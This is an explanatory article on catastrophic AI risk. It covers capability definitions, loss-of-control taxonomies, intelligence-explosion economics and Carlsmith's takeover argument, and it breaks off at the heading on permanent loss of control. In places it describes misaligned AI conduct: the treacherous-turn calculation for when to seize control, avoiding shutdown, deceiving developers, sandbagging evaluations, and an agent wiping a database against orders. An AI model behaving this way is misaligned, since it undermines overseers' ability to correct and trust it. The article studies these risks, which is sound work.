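# Pathways from advanced AI to catastrophe, and how the distance to dangerous capabilities is assessed

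## What do "superintelligence-level risk" and "distance to advanced AI" mean?

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how very capable AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and how far current systems are from having the abilities to do so. For decades, only a few mathematicians and philosophers studied the subject, but lawmakers now address it too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the safety incidents that developers must report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk that they must assess.

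The phrase "superintelligence-level risk" combines two measures, the ability of a system and the scale of the harm. A more capable system does not necessarily cause more harm. A system well short of superintelligence might help a group start a pandemic, while a superintelligence that did what people wanted might harm nobody.

### Levels of ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual or economic work people do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, a mostly Google DeepMind group, defines it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several other definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". Expert surveys often ask instead about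 "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that match or outdo an ordinary person in most occupations. Another approach, drawn from psychometrics, scores a model on ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. A system could score well on these tests and still fail at most jobs, so a forecast date for AGI means little without the definition it uses.

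Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues define it unusually concretely, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. Most other definitions set a much lower bar because they compare the AI with individual people.

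The breadth requirement explains why a machine can be superhuman in one field without being a superintelligence. AlphaGo beat the best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins better than any person can, yet neither can do anything outside its field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such systems "domain-specific" superintelligences, as *AI as IA* (2025) recounts, and keeps them apart from superintelligence proper. A formal measure that Genewein and colleagues borrow, the Legg-Hutter score, makes the same point in mathematics:

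Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, the sum runs over every computable task μ, V is the reward the system can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks get more weight. A system that plays Go perfectly maximises only one of the infinitely many terms. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to ground the idea that intelligence is a continuum.

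General-purpose models are harder to place than AlphaGo because their abilities are broad but uneven, a profile researchers call "jagged". In 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. In February of that year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, still listed counting the objects in a picture among the things leading models did badly.

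### From Good to Bostrom

People worried about machines surpassing humans before these terms existed. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) traces this worry in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* through Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines would eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener, who cautioned in 1960 against machines whose purposes do not match human wishes.

Later writers built on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In a passage that Connolly, Althaus and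 Skipper quote in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Bostrom made that clause the main subject. In the late 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, and argued that it would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. By 2002 he was warning that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the case at length. In a review, Brundage (2015) found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Kasirzadeh writes that arguments of this kind usually rest on two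 theses. The first is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and the second is that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to protect themselves and gather resources.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom also supplied the standard definition of the harm. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he applied the term "existential risk" to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the harm has to be permanent, he counted a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Later writers mostly refer to humanity instead of intelligent life, and define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential.

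Catastrophic risk is a wider class than existential risk. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as catastrophic. The boundary of existential risk is not sharp. Greaves (2023) surveys possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds it unclear, among other things, whether the loss should be defined in terms of potential or expected value. Extinction counts under any definition, but permanent machine rule over a surviving humanity is a harder case, because whether it counts depends on how much that future would be worth.

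### Pathways, and two ways of sorting them

A pathway is a causal story that leads from advanced AI to catastrophe. Many researchers call this a "threat model", and *Solving the Right Problem* uses that term. The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute began that review because the field had no consolidated overview of its scenarios. Chin avoids "threat model" because "threat" suggests an attacker, and some pathways have none. He breaks each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant biological skill, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The skill is a dangerous capability, which means an ability that a pathway needs. Most dangerous capabilities also have good uses. The same biological skill, for example, serves medical research.

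The most common way to sort these risks is by cause. In misalignment, an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Systemic effects come from the wide adoption of AI across society and can occur without any single system or user being at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same categories, but replaces misalignment with "malfunctions" to include unreliability. Other authors add races between developers or failures inside organisations, and Chin calls the existing categories "fairly subjective". The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. For example, restricting who can use a model can reduce misuse but does very little about misalignment.

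Kasirzadeh instead classifies catastrophes by how they unfold. Under her *decisive* hypothesis, catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an uncontrollable superintelligence. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Both paths end in an event, but on the accumulative path the trigger may be modest, and what happened in the years before it explains most of the collapse.

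The two classifications can be combined. Misuse, for example, can be decisive, as in the release of an engineered pathogen, or accumulative, as in years of AI-made propaganda and surveillance. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, is also slow, but it need not end in a collapse.

### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" can describe anything from an AI shopping assistant that disobeys its user to the end of human history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European code refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, could already describe some cases today.

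To separate the cases, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The researchers rated those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees of loss of control.

| Degree | Scale of harm | Can people contain it? | Example |
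|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion | Yes, at little or no cost | An agent told only to find the cheapest option buys it without asking |
| Bounded loss of control | From about $1.4 billion to just short of existential catastrophe | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people take the systems offline |
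| Strict loss of control | Existential catastrophe | No | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a United States government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the bounded class, and the other four, all extinctions, fall in the strict class. No concrete scenario fell below the lower boundary, so Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control proper, though they say some may be early warnings.

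The boundaries are rough. Stix and colleagues put the top of their scale at $550 trillion, about 400,000 times the lower threshold, so "bounded" covers everything from a bad cyberattack to a global disaster. They used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the chart cannot show a harm that is severe but brief, or mild but lasting. They left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain to estimate in dollars. The taxonomy is best at its intended purpose of distinguishing incidents that people can end from those they cannot.

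### What a system can do, tends to do, and has the chance to do

Developers build general-purpose models in stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called "weights", to reduce its errors. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies, such as a correct answer in mathematics. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, so developers must discover much of it by testing. An AI agent is a model running inside software called scaffolding. The scaffolding supplies tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and lets the model take many steps towards a goal with little supervision.

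An AI agent needs more than a dangerous capability to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Stix and colleagues cite an incident that shows all three on a small scale, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The agent was able to delete data, it acted against an instruction, and it had access to the live database. With read-only access, the same agent with the same tendency could not have deleted the data.

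The role of each condition depends on the cause. In misuse, the harmful intention is the user's, and the relevant tendency of the model is how readily it complies. In systemic pathways, opportunity matters most, because people hand over one function after another. Stix and colleagues recommend that governments act first on opportunity, which covers where a system operates, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do with them. They recommend this because anyone can inspect a list of permissions, while experts do not agree on which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

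### Distance as three uncertain quantities

"How far away is dangerous AI?" sounds like a request for a date. An answer needs the present level of the relevant capability, the level at which harm becomes possible, and the rate of progress between them. If capability grows by regular doublings, the arithmetic is short:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ present level)

Suppose, for illustration, that we measure capability by the length of the software tasks an agent can complete, in hours of skilled human work, and that the present level is 16 hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a doubling time of about seven months for the complexity of such tasks. Progress may be faster, so the table also shows a doubling time half as long.

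| Assumed danger level | Doublings needed | Months, if doubling takes 7 | Months, if doubling takes 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours (four working days) | 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 512 hours (about three months' work) | 5 | 35 | 17.5 |
| 8,192 hours (about four years' work) | 9 | 63 | 31.5 |

Uncertainty about the rate changes the answer by a factor of two, along a row, while uncertainty about the danger level changes it by a factor of nine, down a column. These ratios depend on the assumptions, and if the danger level were well understood, the rate would be the main unknown. But if the true danger level were 16 hours or less, the distance would already be zero, and measuring the rate could not show this.

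The danger level is also the quantity with the least evidence behind it. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities loss of control requires, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become critical. Developers set thresholds in their safety policies, but these mark where stronger safeguards begin, and nobody has observed a catastrophe that could be used to calibrate them. The danger level also depends on the environment. For example, better-defended computer networks raise the skill an attacker needs. When a pathway requires several capabilities at once, its distance depends on the capability that AI develops last.

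Even the present level of capability is uncertain, because tests before release do not reliably predict performance in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evaluation gap". Tests can overstate the ability of a model that handles tidy questions well but does poorly on messy work. They can also understate ability, as in some experiments where models scored below their usual level after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment.

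Genewein and colleagues estimate the rate of progress from its inputs. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms. They also cite an estimate of sixfold yearly growth for algorithms alone, which would double the combined figure to 22.5 and result in eight times as much effective compute after three years. They are also unsure how compute translates into ability, and consider it possible that exponential growth in compute produces only linear gains in ability or that ability grows exponentially too.

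The formula above assumes a constant doubling time. If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the nine doublings in the bottom row would take about 43 months instead of 63.

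## How could AI that does AI research lead to superintelligence?

AI progress speeds up from one doubling to the next only if better AI adds to research faster than the remaining problems get harder. I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that it might not if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. Economists have modeled the question using quantities they can estimate. Some estimates imply that progress would speed up, and others imply that it would not.

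### The loop, step by step

Developers improve AI either by using more computing power or by writing better software, which here means everything except the chips, including network architectures, training methods, data and scaffolding. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines what would happen if AI took over all of the software research. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run hundreds of thousands of copies. Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy can do a researcher's job, the developer can set them all to improving software. Better software then lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which look for the next improvement.

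If AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, Forethought calls the result a "software intelligence explosion". *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software feedback loop as one of three. This loop could be especially fast because nobody has to build a factory to complete a cycle.

The loop does not directly harm anyone, but it shortens the time people have to notice and correct a fault in an AI system. A system with given abilities and goals is about as dangerous whether it took ten years of human research or one year of automated research to build. If a safety review takes four months and progress runs at three times the old rate, then by the end of the review the newest model will be ahead of the reviewed one by what used to be a year of progress. Forethought also points out that many proposed rules are based on chips or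 training compute, and would miss a jump in ability that came from software alone. Cunningham and colleagues add that a small technical lead over rival companies or countries could widen into a large gap in power.

### The growth model

Forethought illustrates the two opposing forces with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the pair writes the next three papers in a month and a half, and later doublings keep getting faster. If each doubling needs three times as many, the pair takes three months to write six papers, and then four AI researchers take four and a half months to write 18. If the number of papers needed doubles each time, every doubling takes two months, because the number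 of researchers doubles too.

The general version is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress of any kind:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the level of software, measured for example by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. R is the research input at that moment, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, since two researchers working in parallel rarely achieve twice as much as one. The exponent β describes how quickly easy ideas run out. A larger β means each further improvement takes more work.

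Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(−β) × R^λ. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

The constant c now includes the number of chips. Growth accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long later doublings take if the first takes one month.

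| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | About 93% as long | 0.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | About 11% longer | 2.5 months | 16.7 months |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months, when the equation gives an infinite A. A can't actually become infinite, so r must fall as software approaches its physical limits. In the bottom row, each doubling takes longer than the last, but A still grows a thousandfold in under a year and a half. Over the first few doublings, the length of the first one can therefore matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

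Nobody knows how efficient AI software could become. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the limit at 10^6 to 10^16 times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and assumes that training such an AI takes 10^28. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient at learning before it matched people. The rest of the range comes from guesses about how far better data and better learning algorithms could surpass the brain.

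### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort over the same years. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update adds to its playing strength. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, converted those gains into equivalent computing time and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value above 1.

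For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of publishing authors. The central estimates of r all exceed 1, but each rests on effectively one data point. For the US economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32, which suggests that software responds unusually well to research.

Most of these data measure the computing power needed to train a system, but the loop in the equation depends on the computing power needed to run one. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore focuses mainly on how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. He pools that figure with three estimates of training efficiency and divides the result by the growth of staff at AI companies. Alongside his own estimates, he lists separate ones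 for language models and computer vision from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Source | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Stockfish chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
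| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, heavily adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Forethought's estimate of r rests more on judgement than on measurement. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought raises this to about 4, because efficiency gains also make it possible to train more capable models and because post-training brings further improvements. It then lowers the figure to 1.2, mainly because the number of chips stops growing and the easiest ideas have already been found. The upward adjustments nearly triple the starting value and the downward ones cut the result by 70%, so a modest change to any of them could move r below the threshold of 1.

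### Does scarce computing power stop the loop?

The equation treats researchers as the only input to research, but they also need computing power for experiments. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that a thousand people used to share, they might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need for computing power one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

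How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists express that as an elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what an explosion requires in each case:

- If σ is above 1, researchers can replace experiments well enough that the original condition, r above 1, still applies.
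- If σ equals 1, extra researchers still help, but only in proportion to labour's share of research input. With a share of one half, r would have to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

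Ho and Whitfill use the middle case. They put computing power at about two-thirds of research input, which divides the effective returns by about three and brings them below 1.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 company-years of data from 2014 to 2024 on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing and staff are probably good substitutes. On this reading, σ is 2.58 and computing power would not be a bottleneck.

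They then ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

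The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. It is also hard to reconcile with an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The favourable result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

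The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Forethought argues that they often do. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and efficiency gains mean that an experiment of a given size needs less computing power. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. But small experiments help little if the useful discoveries appear only at full scale. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale.

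If that pattern is a law of AI research, AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips would exhaust most of the available gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the pattern may instead exist because companies expected to keep buying chips, and so looked for methods suited to large scale. AI systems doing research without new chips might look for other kinds of methods and find more gains.

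Interviews with researchers at AI companies, cited by Forethought, suggest that computing power limits progress less than Ho and Whitfill assume. The researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow their progress by 40%. If computing made up two-thirds of research input, the equation with λ at 0.6 would predict a slowdown of about 60%. But the researchers were imagining a cut from present levels, and computing power could limit progress much more once AI had multiplied the labour hundreds of times.

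### Training runs, data and tasks that resist automation

Training a leading model can take months. If every generation needs a full training run before it can help design the next, new generations cannot arrive faster than that. Forethought replies that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make training three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for a stronger model. When Forethought added retraining to its simulations, its broad conclusions held. Training is only part of the interval between generations. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, lists rising validation costs among the factors that could slow progress and notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the time to the next.

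Data could run short as well. Models have improved partly by learning from more and better examples, and AIs doing research inside a data centre cannot quickly collect years of experience in hospitals or factories. Forethought responds that software progress includes learning the same skill from less data, and that a more efficient learning algorithm found inside a data centre would very likely work outside it. This argument is persuasive about the quantity of data needed, but it is weaker if much of what researchers have recorded as software progress came from better data, as one writer cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues.

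A shortage of real-world data might also make the acceleration uneven across abilities. AI can check its own work quickly in programming and mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues consider a self-sustaining acceleration in such narrow abilities more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. An AI that improved extremely fast at optimising code could remain mediocre at running a company or judging people. It would not be a superintelligence unless the narrow gains led to a method for learning everything else.

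The simple growth model also treats quantity as a replacement for quality. Tadepalli objects that it implies enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and nothing could replace the remaining 10%, research would go at most ten times faster. If researchers could partly work around the human tasks, the limit would rise to about 370 times, using Tadepalli's preferred value for how well tasks replace one another.

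In his model, an explosion requires both the cost of running AI and the share of work that only people can do to fall fast enough. He estimates that share from the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, which has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. The return on this automation is 3.45, well above the required 1, while the return on cutting running costs is only 1.07. Both requirements hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this figure is not a probability.

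That result depends on task length being a good measure of difficulty. Choosing a research direction may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of routine programming. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so his 49% is not a rebuttal to Whitfill and Wu. He also omits some things that could speed up progress, such as AI with better research judgement than any person.

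### The cases for a fast and a slow rise

Forethought's simulations produce a fast rise under fairly ordinary assumptions. In them, full automation first speeds up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and r then determines whether the pace increases or declines. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that more than three years of overall AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that six years of progress could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times faster than before. These figures assume that human approval doesn't slow the work and that gains in computing efficiency keep improving abilities as they have in the past.

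Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra reasons that researchers' work must have sped up by much more. Software is only one source of progress, so it has to advance two to three times faster to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, which implies that labour has sped up four to nine times. She settles on about ten because ideas have also become harder to find. If this acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

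The square root also weakens her extrapolation. If labour and experiments matter equally, each doubling of labour speeds up software progress by only about 41%. On fixed chips, r would then have to exceed 2 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Forethought's assumptions imply an r of 2.4 before its allowance for experiments, but the central estimates that Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill, and Tadepalli give for chess, computer vision and language models are all below 2. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs unusually high returns, plentiful new chips, or AI that makes much better use of each experiment.

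Cunningham and colleagues make the best quantitative case for a slower rise. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. One point corresponds to about 15% more effective compute. Past data suggest that software efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, so each point must also add about 15% to research effort for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. Even if AI had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic staff reported in a survey, the gain would be only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

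Their calculation averages over more than a year in which the benefit per point was probably rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. The case for a slow rise therefore also depends on research continuing to need large experiments, and humans for some important tasks, as AI improves. Historical evidence gives this some support. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because researchers needed each new generation of chips to find the next algorithms.

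Companies will probably keep buying chips while this happens. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and ease the shortage that could stop a software-only explosion. Epoch AI therefore considers accelerating growth much easier to reach with software and hardware together than with software alone. Because expanding hardware depends on factories, electricity and construction permits, this combined growth would probably happen more slowly and leave people more time to intervene.

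## How could misaligned AI systems take control from people?

A takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against people's will, requires systems that pursue the wrong goals and people who fail to stop them, so faster AI progress alone would not cause one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided this scenario into six premises and assigned a probability to each. He ended the forecast at 2070 because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

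The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model includes a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.

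Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true. The last column gives the combined answers of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who reviewed the argument in 2023.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
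| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
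| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was therefore about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three, so they disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after companies deployed badly aligned systems.

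### Would anyone build such systems?

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. Someone who doubts that AI will match people at everything by 2070 could still accept the premise, since it requires AI to outperform people only at some tasks that bring power.

The main objection to the incentives premise is that companies might not need planning agents, because collections of specialised programs, none of which plans or understands its own strategic position, might do most of the useful work. Carlsmith replied that planning helps with many of the tasks people want done, and that it might emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. He uses "incentives" in a weak sense. If the only tables a factory can make are flammable and people buy them, there is an incentive to make flammable tables,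 even though everyone would prefer safe ones. Events since 2021 have supported his reply, because AI companies now train general-purpose agents that work towards a goal for hours or days.

### Why almost any goal makes power useful

Money, computing power, influence and continued operation help with most goals, so an agent that plans well has a reason to pursue them whatever its final goal is, even if it has no hostility toward people. Carlsmith argues that a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to fix the problem, unlike an ordinary industrial accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up.

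A simple example shows why the claim covers so many goals. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or avoid shutdown and choose among nine others. If we pick its goal at random, so that each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to rank highest, avoiding shutdown is the better choice nine times out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021).

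But developers do not pick goals at random, and they could train an agent to accept being switched off. The result explains why they would have to work against power-seeking, but it does not show that they would fail.

### How training could produce the wrong goals

An AI system can become misaligned because its developers reward the wrong thing, which researchers call outer misalignment. For example, if a police department rewards a system for reducing reported crime, the system earns as much reward for suppressing reports as for preventing crimes. In inner misalignment, the developers choose a sensible target, but the system learns a different goal that happened to score well during training. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people have many other goals and often use contraception.

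Carlsmith expects both kinds of problem to make goals hard to control, because developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour but don't directly control or understand its objectives. Testing would reveal many of the resulting faults, but not the "treacherous turn" described in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong.

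A misaligned AI system could cooperate at first and later try to seize control without any change in its goals. Suppose it values full control at 100, continued operation under supervision at 10, and being shut down at 0. If an attempt to seize control has a 5% chance of success and failure means shutdown, the attempt has an expected value of 5, so cooperating is the better plan. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected value rises to 20 and the attempt becomes the better plan. The system would cooperate in tests carried out while the chance is below 10%, as would a system that really did want to help, so those tests could not distinguish between the two.

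According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), such a system would need situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. It would also have to care about outcomes beyond its current task, expect to gain from deployment, and deceive its developers without getting caught. Carlsmith considers this combination fairly specific and is unsure how common it would be, especially as developers will be looking for it.

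He had other reasons for assigning no more than 40% to the premise that alignment is difficult. Strong training against visible power-seeking might remove most of it. Companies also risk lawsuits, regulation and public anger if they release systems they do not trust. For the purposes of the premise, a system is safe enough if it never seeks power in the situations it actually encounters, even if it is not perfectly aligned. Developers can influence those situations by limiting the system's abilities and access.

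A company could deploy a dangerous AI system even if the system deceived nobody. The system might be so profitable that managers accept the risk, or they might overestimate their ability to control it. They might also fear that a less careful rival will release one first.

### From a costly failure to permanent loss of control

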